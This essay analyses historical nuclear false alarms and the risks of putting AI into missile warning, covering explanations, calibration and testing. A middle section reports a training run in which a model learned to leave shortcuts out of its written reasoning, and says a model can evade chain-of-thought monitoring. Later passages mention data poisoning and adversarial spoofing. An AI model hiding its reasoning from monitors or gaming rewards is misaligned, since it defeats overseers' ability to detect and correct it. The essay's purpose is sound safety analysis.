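At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to start their engines anyway. Over the next quarter of an hour, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

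Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip for the false warnings. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they didn't show the false numbers it was sending to the other command posts.

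In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, points out that this explanation is incomplete. Stray 2s cannot account for the 9,000 missiles that one command post briefly saw on 28 May, or the six that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that engineers could not get the suspect circuit to fail again.

Hart and Goldwater list three clues that convinced the command posts within minutes that the alert was false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. In the Defense Department memo *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Hart and Goldwater conclude that "the total system worked properly" because people corrected the machine.

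Podvig is less impressed. NORAD assessed the information as false at 2:40, but nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The senators say the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig considers far too generous. The alarm lasted 33 minutes, at least twice as long as the first missiles on the screen would have taken to arrive.

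On 6 June, the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC started its engines again and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference about the warning had ended.

The officers doubted their screens but acted on them anyway, so this was not simple automation bias. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. The order made some sense, since crews can shut engines down but can't save bombers that are still on the ground when missiles land. After June, SAC told the officer that, under most conditions, he should compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers.

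Such precautions carry their own risk because the other side may notice them. Reporters asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### The man on the telephone

In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates writes that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him 250 Soviet missiles were coming. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) and the National Security Archive's 2012 account place the calls in November 1979. Kimball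 (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The time of the calls and the figure of 2,200 fit the June alarm, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles.

Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later, so some details may be embellished. If the account is roughly right, officers with direct sensor feeds doubted the warning within minutes, while Brzezinski, the president's adviser, had only a telephone and believed it. He did ask Odom to confirm the attack before calling Carter, but the answer had to come from people who could still see the separate sensors.

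Odom had already received a similar call. He told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon had phoned him at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One of three West Coast radars indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

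### What Petrov could have set off

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether to believe the warnings. The satellites had wrongly registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, though missiles from the United States would not have risen above the radars' horizon until well into their half-hour flight. He reported a false alarm, though he later admitted he had been unsure, and his report was confirmed only when no missiles appeared.

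Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, commanded no missiles and had no authority to order a launch. If he had confirmed the warning, it would have gone to senior commanders and perhaps to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and radars could still have contradicted it. His confirmation could have put the Soviet leadership on alert over a false warning, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. That would have been very dangerous, but nobody knows how likely Andropov was to accept the warning.

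Podvig writes that an operator is not much help if they can't work out that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, though he notes that Petrov's story is a bit more complicated. The reasoning was good, but it depended on the error being small. If the clouds had produced 500 false missiles instead of five, Petrov would have lost his best reason for doubt.

### When the missile is real

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket climbing from the coast of Norway. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but to the radar crew it could have been a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile would have left Russia's leaders perhaps ten minutes to respond. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crew. Russian nuclear forces went on high alert for about eight minutes, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the nuclear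 briefcase. The rocket's path then showed that it was not heading for Russia.

There is no good public evidence that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch, although some accounts describe him as within minutes of doing so. He said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, but specialists disagree about how seriously Moscow took the warning.

A second kind of sensor would not have settled this alarm, because there really was a rocket. American officers had the same problem in March 1980, when the possible paths of a Soviet missile launched in a training exercise included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, they ended their threat assessment conference after five minutes, once they had determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. In both cases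 people needed to know where the rocket was going, and had to wait to find out. In the Norwegian case they could also have read the notice, and even simple software that matched announced launches against radar tracks would have been useful.

### Two weapons that fired

Nobody fired in response to these alarms, but crews of automated air-defence weapons have sometimes fired on the wrong target. In two well-known cases, they made opposite mistakes. The US Army's ground-based Patriot missile system and the Navy's ship-based Aegis system have similar modes. Crews can identify targets themselves, let the system identify them and then approve each shot, or let it fire automatically unless someone stops it.

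During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misclassified and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, so a human in the loop made a commission error by confirming the engagement. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave very little time to respond, and critics said the training drilled routines at the expense of judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given crews a reason to trust it.

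In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The crew reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. "Identified" may be too strong, since the crew still had to interpret altitude readings and transponder signals, but the data contradicted their belief. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the aircraft's approach as one. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark, another American ship, the year before.

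The Army and the Navy trained people differently. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track, which they could do by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning, and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to the contact. It also told crews that if time was short and they received no correct response, they must assume the contact was an enemy. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on the machine than the Navy did, and that neither approach removed the risk.

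This comparison can't show how much the training mattered. The Navy manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it may not describe what the Vincennes crew had learned. The incidents also happened in different wars, and a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile has more reason to hurry than a ship's crew watching an airliner.

The Vincennes case shows that distrust of machines is not enough protection, because the crew needed to trust the altitude reading more than their own expectations. In a nuclear crisis, an AI that clearly pointed out a fact officers were overlooking could make their decisions safer.

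### What a clean record proves

Brown assured Carter in 1980 that there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data. The record supports some confidence, since people caught every false alarm described here before anyone launched a missile, often quickly.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, replies that the same errors could have ended worse during Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation. Wright also credits luck, noting that tensions were low in November 1979. This explanation fits June 1980 less well, because officers still recognised the errors then, even though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had worsened relations. But no one has tested these checks during a war between the two countries.

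There are also too few serious false alarms to prove much. If the checks had a 45% chance of failing in each one, they would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so the five best-known alarms can't rule out a failure rate that high. Hart and Goldwater report 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Counting all of them as successes would make a failure rate above about 2% unlikely, but most were probably easy to dismiss, and the failure rate that matters is the one for hard cases.

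A mistaken nuclear launch could have left survivors to record it, so the absence of one is real evidence that the checks against launch have worked. But the cases available for study come only from a world in which those checks held, and the public knows far more about American alarms than about Soviet, Chinese or Pakistani ones.

As of October 1980, the American military had never convened the conference that brings in the president. These cases therefore show that officers can stop false alarms, but they provide almost no evidence of how a president would respond to one.

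### Which checks would survive AI?

In most of these checks, a person compared two sources of information. If an AI combined the evidence first, some of these comparisons would become impossible unless the designers preserved them.

| Alarm | What exposed the error | Would the check survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1960, moon | Khrushchev's visit to New York, in the usual telling | Yes, if officers could challenge the AI's result |
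| 1979, test data | Direct satellite and radar feeds | Only if command posts kept those feeds |
| 1980, chip | Direct feeds, odd numbers, screens that disagreed | Partly: one shared assessment would hide disagreements |
| 1983, sunlight | Too few missiles, no radar confirmation | Only if the officer saw the number and the source |
| 1995, rocket | The flight path | Yes, if people had time to wait |

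The 1980 fault shows that an AI's ability to catch an error depends on where it is in the warning system. The faulty chip was in the equipment that turned the computers' analysis of sensor data into messages. Even if an AI at NORAD had correctly concluded that there was no attack, the chip would have corrupted its message. An AI at SAC that compared NORAD's messages with the direct feeds could have caught the error almost immediately.

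The false data also looked absurd, which helped the officers. The number of missiles kept jumping, and the data showed that 220 had already landed, though no one had noticed any impacts. An AI trained to produce a coherent assessment might play down such oddities, or conclude that the radars that detected nothing were broken. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown the output of a sophisticated algorithm instead of a number. Calling NORAD might not have helped, because the people there might not have known how the algorithm reached its result either.

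Hart and Goldwater wanted the people who judge whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it. That separation protects against error because the two groups can disagree. If both groups relied on the same AI assessment, consulting each other would no longer provide an independent check, even if they worked in different buildings under different commanders.

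## Would explanations let a leader judge the AI's assessment?

A common answer to Podvig's worry about sophisticated algorithms is that the algorithms should be transparent, so that people can see the reasons for their conclusions. But a military could make an AI transparent in at least four ways. It could show people the sensor data behind an assessment, a numerical confidence level, an explanation of the conclusion, or documents on how the developers built the system and where it fails. The table gives rough estimates of how long each would take different people to use.

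| | Engineer | Duty officer | Adviser | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | hours or days | 1 to 6 minutes | only by asking an officer | only by asking an officer |
| Stated confidence | seconds to read, months to test | seconds to read | seconds to read | seconds to read |
| Explanation | hours or days | 1 to 5 minutes | 1 to 5 minutes, if it is in plain words | about a minute to hear, no time to check |
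| Documentation | days | in training | hours, before any crisis | a short briefing, before any crisis |

The duty officer's time for sensor data is based on how quickly officers identified the November 1979 alarm as false. The other times are guesses, but the general pattern doesn't depend on them. During an attack, a president without help could absorb the confidence figure and perhaps a sentence or two of explanation. Anything more would have to come through people who could look at the data or had studied the system beforehand.

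A leader would need a lot of time to study an explanation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a general-purpose AI model, runs to 217 pages, yet the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still found many results hard to interpret in his review, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Documents also leave out failures that nobody has thought to test for. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help it hide something. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

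### Why the software is hard to read

An engineer can read an ordinary program. If a missile filter rejects any track below a certain speed, the engineer can find that rule and ask whether the speed is right. A machine-learning system has no written rules of this kind. As Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, training adjusts a vast number of internal values called parameters, which hold everything the system has learnt. People can inspect every parameter and still be unable to say what rule they add up to. Lin adds that machine learning finds statistical associations rather than causes. It can establish that a heat signature resembles those of past missiles, but not what produced the heat this time.

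Researchers can recover part of the missing explanation with methods such as feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In a simple version, an engineer removes one part of the input and checks how the output changes. If removing the radar data lowers an attack score only from 94% to 93%, nearly all of the score came from something other than radar.

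*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained on several kinds of data often rely on whichever kind is easiest to learn from, and that a model's accuracy doesn't reveal which one it used. An AI could therefore receive both infrared and radar data, as dual phenomenology requires, but base its conclusion on infrared alone. Attribution might expose this during development, but it's less dependable as evidence in a crisis because different attribution methods often give conflicting answers about the same model and case. The paper also found that researchers still rarely test these tools with the people who would use them to make decisions.

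Researchers can also inspect a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it produces as it processes an input. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the pattern that goes with a particular concept. Companies now use probes in products. Mowshowitz lists "introspection probes", presumably of this kind, among Google's tools for catching misuse of Gemini 4 Argon. In a warning system, a probe might detect that the software had represented a track as sunlight even though it reported a missile. But the engineers would need to know in advance which concepts to look for and have examples of each. They have thousands of examples of sunlight but none of a nuclear attack. Even when a probe detects a concept, that doesn't establish that the concept affected the model's conclusion.

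The third source is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps that many language models write out before they answer. An adviser could read it without technical training, unlike the other two sources. A simple filter for infrared tracks doesn't produce a chain of thought, but an AI that combined sensor data with intelligence reports might.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes called this kind of monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity" in the subtitle of a joint paper (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). Google counts it among its most effective ways of monitoring its models. According to the Google DeepMind safety team's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, models tend to reason in language people can understand because they learnt from human text. The team is nevertheless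 preparing in case models stop doing so.

Training can accidentally make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning credit without properly doing the task) mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to the passage of the safety report that Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving, but the figures together suggest that unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2).

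In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. This was a small run that didn't feed into any product, and Google says it avoids training its models against its monitors. But a military contractor could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the trainers of a warning system mark down any assessment whose reasoning includes "assume the radar is broken", because a good analyst shouldn't assume that. The model could earn the same marks by learning to stop making the assumption or by learning to make it without writing it down.

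Models can also hide their reasoning on purpose. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade this kind of monitoring when it has an incentive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. For missile warning, omission seems a more likely problem than deliberate hiding. Even before the penalty took effect, the model did not mention about one in nine of its shortcuts.

Written reasoning is more useful for raising doubts about an AI's assessment than for settling them. An officer who reads that the AI assumed a radar failure has an excellent reason to call the radar site, but learns much less if no such assumption appears.

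### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even a perfectly accurate explanation would be of little use if it made people accept all of the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An experiment that measures this has to count how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice.

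Mishra and colleagues studied 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or judging used cars. Each participant looked at 16 listings, with photographs and technical details, and decided whether the price was reasonable. An AI that was right three-quarters of the time provided its own assessment. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Some saw the AI's separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the technical details alone, as well as its overall assessment.

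| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall opinion only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate opinions shown too | 74.7% | 35.8% |

The top two rows and the bottom two divide the same people in different ways. Explanations made people more willing to accept right advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. The small fall in the second column could be due to chance. Showing the separate opinions made people accept more advice, both right and wrong.

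Participants who got both features still made more correct decisions (66.9%) than those who got neither (61.8%). One would expect this when people agree more often with an AI that is usually right. If they had always agreed with it, they would have been right 75% of the time. When they overrode the AI, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one more than twice as often as the reverse.

The benefit disappears if the AI is usually wrong. Showing the separate opinions raised acceptance of right advice by 4.9 percentage points and lowered rejection of wrong advice by 6.1. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, this improves decisions only when more than about 55% of the advice is right. In the hypothetical warning system described earlier, only 9% of alarms were real. People who responded to those alarms as the participants responded to car prices would judge 44% of them correctly with the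 overall opinion alone, and 39% with the separate opinions added. Officers would probably respond differently to missile alarms, but the calculation shows that a feature that improves decisions in an ordinary test could worsen them when most alarms are false.

The experiment also complicates the case for showing infrared and radar separately. Participants took agreement between the two opinions as proof, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when its opinions agreed. When the opinions conflicted, participants behaved much as if they hadn't seen them. Participants couldn't have known that agreement was uninformative in this experiment, and agreement between independent sensors is strong evidence. But both opinions came from the same model, GPT-5.1, so they were more like two warning channels that pass through the same software. An officer would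 be better off with the radar crew's own report than with one AI's separate opinions of the radar and infrared data.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate opinions only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability. Explaining the conflict seems right, but hiding the opinions when they agree could backfire, since officers would soon learn that their absence meant agreement.

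Other experiments have mostly had similar results. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations often make AI more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In one study they cover, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps marking the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps helped when the AI was right and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest. Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, found that explanations did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it, though they saved time and often improved accuracy.

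Changing the length or format of explanations may not solve the problem. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 220 psychiatrists in which very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In another study, 1,403 people choosing job candidates found complex explanations hard to process. An officer with a few minutes would need something between the two, and might still be misled. A study of chemotherapy prescriptions tried several formats, and none significantly improved people's ability to spot bad recommendations.

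### When checking is cheap

Explanations did help in one set of experiments, in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti summarise, argue that people check the advice if doing so seems worth the effort. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) sums up the result: explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if the explanations make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI.

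Finding a route through a large maze is hard, but it is easy to follow a suggested route and see whether it hits a wall. The used-car explanations, by contrast, gave participants an argument to weigh but no quick way to discover that it was wrong.

A warning system could give either kind of explanation. It might report that a track's infrared signature closely matches a known Russian missile. The duty officer could find this convincing but would need a specialist, and probably an hour, to check it. Or it might report that a real missile on this path should appear on a particular radar by 02:31, which the officer could check by calling the radar site at that time. Checking a prediction like that would have exposed the false alarm of November 1979 at once.

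Explanations may also help when they contain visible mistakes. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular, an effect that most explanations don't produce. The jumping numbers on SAC's screen in 1980 similarly gave staff a reason to doubt a false warning.

Some researchers would rather give people the evidence than explain the AI's conclusion. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, treats these as the two main approaches to reducing over-reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, while people who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more. These are correlations, and the one reported for explanations is weak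 (0.26). People who distrust an AI may seek out the evidence, rather than becoming more careful because they saw it.

Access to the data wouldn't fully solve the problem either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form of the bias, in which people don't look at readily available evidence against the machine, from a strong form, in which they know about that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Putting the radar report next to the AI's assessment would help with the weak form. An officer with the strong form would see that the report contradicted the AI and conclude that the radar was broken.

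This checking takes time. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people with less time to make a final decision stuck more closely to the AI's suggestion, while those who had longer to study the problem before seeing the suggestion trusted their own judgement more. A president may therefore benefit more from two minutes with the basic facts before hearing the AI's conclusion than from a good explanation that arrives with one minute left.

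### What would "95% likely" mean?

A confidence figure takes the least time to read, so it is the most likely to reach the president. It is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 95% happen about 95% of the time. If software labels 200 tracks as "95% likely to be a missile" and only 160 turn out to be missiles, instead of about 190, the software is overconfident, and its engineers can correct the display to 80%.

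States launch hundreds of rockets a year, for tests and to put satellites in orbit. A warning system can build up a record of how accurately it judges whether a hot object is a rocket and where it will land, because the right answer is later known in each case. It can't do the same for "95% likely to be an attack". To calibrate that figure, someone would have to collect the occasions on which the system reported it and count how many were attacks, and without any real attacks the count is zero.

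If the system has reported 95% three times and been wrong each time, the figure is almost certainly too high, since a calibrated system would be wrong three times in a row only about once in 8,000 tries (0.05³). If it has never reported 95%, there is no track record to check the figure against. Years of peace can therefore show that the figure is too high, but not that it is accurate.

Developers would have to use simulated attacks instead. Even if these were perfectly realistic, they would create a problem for the confidence figure. Suppose half of the simulated cases are attacks, so that the software has plenty of examples of each kind, and the software is perfectly calibrated on them. If it reports a 95% chance of attack, the odds are 19 to 1. Since the simulated cases started at even odds, the evidence behind that figure must be 19 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. Where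 attacks are rare, the same evidence would imply a much lower chance of attack.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Correct chance after it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the simulations | 95% |
| 1 in 100, as in a severe crisis | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000, as on an ordinary day | 0.02% |

A system that displayed 95% in all three cases would be right only in the first. Engineers could adjust the figure for the real rate of attacks, but nobody knows that rate. A more honest display might give only the ratio, such as "this evidence is 19 times more likely if there is an attack than if there is not". Officers and advisers could then argue openly about how likely an attack was beforehand, instead of relying on a number that contains a hidden political forecast. However, a president who had just been woken up might not understand the ratio.

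A simpler approach would be to limit the software to estimates that can be calibrated. "95% likely to be a rocket, and 90% likely to land in the Pacific" is a less complete answer for a president than "95% likely to be an attack", but engineers could check both of its probabilities against a record of real launches.

### Opaque experts and opaque instruments

One could object that this holds AI to a higher standard than people or other machines. A president can't inspect a general's brain, and probably can't explain how a radar works. People's accounts of their own decisions are also unreliable. Pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study, for example, remembered cues that had never been there. We trust doctors and thermometers because they have been right before, and on this view we should also trust an AI with a good enough record.

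This is correct for much of the work in a warning system. A filter that sorts thousands of infrared tracks soon builds up a record, so operators can check how often it is wrong without following its calculations. But neither the software nor the officers have a record of deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way, so the software's lack of one can't be the whole reason to trust people more.

Engineers understand the physics of an instrument well enough to predict how it will behave in conditions they haven't encountered before. After the Greenland radar picked up the moon, they could rule out every error of that kind by rejecting late echoes. If a neural network made the same mistake, they could retrain it on echoes from the moon, but they would be less sure what it would do with the next unfamiliar echo.

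The difference between AI and human assessors is smaller than it used to be. Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles drew on knowledge from outside his job, but a current language model could make the same argument, and officers could question it about its answer. But copies of one model would tend to share their mistakes, whereas officers at different command posts can still disagree.

A track record also applies only to a particular version of the software. An officer who has shown good judgement for twenty years will still have most of it after a training course, but retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways its developers don't expect, as Google's penalty did. If a military updated its warning model every six months, the version in use would never have a track record longer than six months.

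## How can a system be tested for an attack that has never happened?

A newly updated warning model has no track record, and building one takes much longer than it might seem. Suppose a system assesses the situation once a day and has the same small chance, p, of raising a false alarm each time. Its chance of getting through n days without one is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, statisticians usually discard any value of p that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the one for which

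(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| False-alarm rate to rule out | Clean days needed | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 days | 3,000 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 days | 30,000 | 82 |
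| 1 in 1 million days | 3 million | 8,200 |

By this rule, a warning system that has run for twenty years without a false alarm could still average one every seven years.

Aircraft engineers have the same problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. To see it fail once, testers would have to run it for more than a million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. For six programs with known failure histories, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

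Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. They also describe a command-and-control system whose testers needed nearly 12 times as much running time to raise its average time between failures less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rarer ones hidden. Any further confidence has to come from outside the test, for example from a simple design or from small changes to a product that people already trust. A large neural network offers little basis for either kind of confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for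 safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

Arguably, no warning system has ever met such a standard. The American one produced at least three serious false alarms between November 1979 and June 1980, so a new system might only need to beat the old one. But even that would take long to demonstrate, because showing that a new system raises fewer than one serious false alarm per decade would still require 30 years without one.

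Even those 30 years might be the wrong kind of evidence, because the rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situation that matters. Consecutive days share the same satellites and much the same politics, and nearly all fall outside a crisis. If severe crises are as rare and short as Barrett and colleagues assumed, it would take about 7,000 years to collect 3,000 crisis days, the number needed to rule out a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 such days. There have been no real trials of whether a system would detect an attack.

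Butler and Finelli point out that testers can sometimes avoid the wait by running a system faster than real time. This is hard with a flight computer, which handles about ten inputs a second, but a system that makes one assessment a day is idle most of the time. If each assessment took a tenth of a second of computing, three million of them would take three and a half days. But testers must also know whether each answer is right, and nobody has three million days of sensor data, since sixty years of recordings would supply only about 22,000.

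### What simulation adds

A simulator can supply the data and the right answers, because its designers decide which days contain an attack. It can also simulate events that no military could stage, such as 500 missiles arriving while two radars are out of service. If software detected all 300 attacks in a simulated test, the rule of three would put its detection rate above 99% with 95% confidence, as long as real attacks resembled the simulated ones.

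Simulated attacks might not be an adequate test, because each one reflects its designers' beliefs about how an enemy would behave. If the designers believe, as Petrov did, that a real attack would be large, and put hundreds of missiles in every simulated attack, the software can get a perfect score by treating any small launch as an error. That software would have been right in 1983, but it would dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at command centres. Another million days of the same simulation would not expose the problem, because none of them would contain a small attack.

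Real crises also differ from the peacetime recordings that designers are likely to use as a background. During a war between nuclear powers, one side may already have bombed radars, jammed communications and fired hundreds of conventional missiles. In February 2025, 30 specialists and officials discussed AI in NC3 at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists. According to the workshop's report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), they considered AI most useful where stakes are low and real data are available, and most risky where stakes are high and there is little "ground truth", meaning data whose correct interpretation is known. Attack warning combines extremely high stakes with very little ground truth.

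The rule of three can understate the risk from an enemy, because it assumes that difficult inputs turn up by chance. If one sensor pattern in a million fools the software, random tests will probably miss it, but an enemy who finds it can use it every time. The enemy might use it to hide an attack, perhaps by making a missile look like a satellite launch. A third party that wanted two nuclear states to fight might instead try to cause a false alarm.

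A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the simulator's accuracy matters. Suppose software has passed enough simulated crisis days to establish that its false-alarm rate in the simulator is below 1 in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that real crises differ from the simulated ones in a way that would make the software raise a false alarm on 1 crisis day in 10. The overall chance of a false alarm on a real crisis day is then about 1 in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1), a thousand times the limit established in the simulator. Simulating more days would not change that figure. Testers could reduce it only by checking the simulator, for instance by seeing whether it can reproduce past incidents that its designers did not use to build it.

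### A test programme, step by step

It makes sense to test the separate components first, since these have the most real data. Testers can give an infrared filter thousands of recorded tracks whose causes are now known. If it rejects 3,000 glints of sunlight without an error, its error rate for glints of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000. Testers should also deliberately corrupt messages, disconnect sensors and delay data feeds. The faulty chip of June 1980 was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages, so a test of the warning computers alone would have missed it.

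Good components don't guarantee a good system, because they may fail together. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A rocket on an unusual path might likewise confuse both an infrared model and a radar model.

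The next step is to replay past false alarms through the whole system. Where the original data are lost, or the sensors have changed too much, testers would have to reconstruct the data. The famous cases are too few to prove much, but failing any of them would be a serious warning. A language model has probably read about Petrov, so it might recognise the incident instead of working out why the alarm was false. Testers could change the details, such as using 50 missiles instead of five, and keep some cases secret from the developers. They should also include real launches, because software that dismissed every alarm would pass a test made up only of false ones.

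In adversarial testing, a team tries to fool the system, both to create a false warning and to hide a real attack. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were also concerned about data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with the training data. A poisoned model might behave normally until it encounters a particular signal, which ordinary tests are unlikely to contain. An adversary might not need access to the data. If a system keeps learning from new observations, a state could teach it to treat a path as safe by launching many harmless rockets along it. If the testers find no weakness, this shows only that a team with a certain amount of skill, time and access failed to find one. They can't estimate a failure rate from the result, because they did not choose their inputs at random.

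The next stage is silent running, in which the new system receives live data beside the existing one, but only the testers see its output. They can investigate every disagreement between the two systems. Three years without a false alarm would rule out a rate of more than about one a year. Counting the alerts that lead officers to hold a conference gives a more useful result than counting days. At the rate that Hart and Goldwater reported, three years would provide nearly 300 such alerts, and if the system made no errors on them, that would put its error rate in such cases below about 1%. But silent running can't show how the system would affect officers, because they don't see its output.

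Crews and software can be tested together in realistic exercises where the software is usually right but testers have planted some errors. The software might report an attack that isn't happening, miss one that is, or dismiss a correct radar reading as a malfunction. Other crews should face the same situations without AI so that testers can measure how much the software changes crews' decisions.

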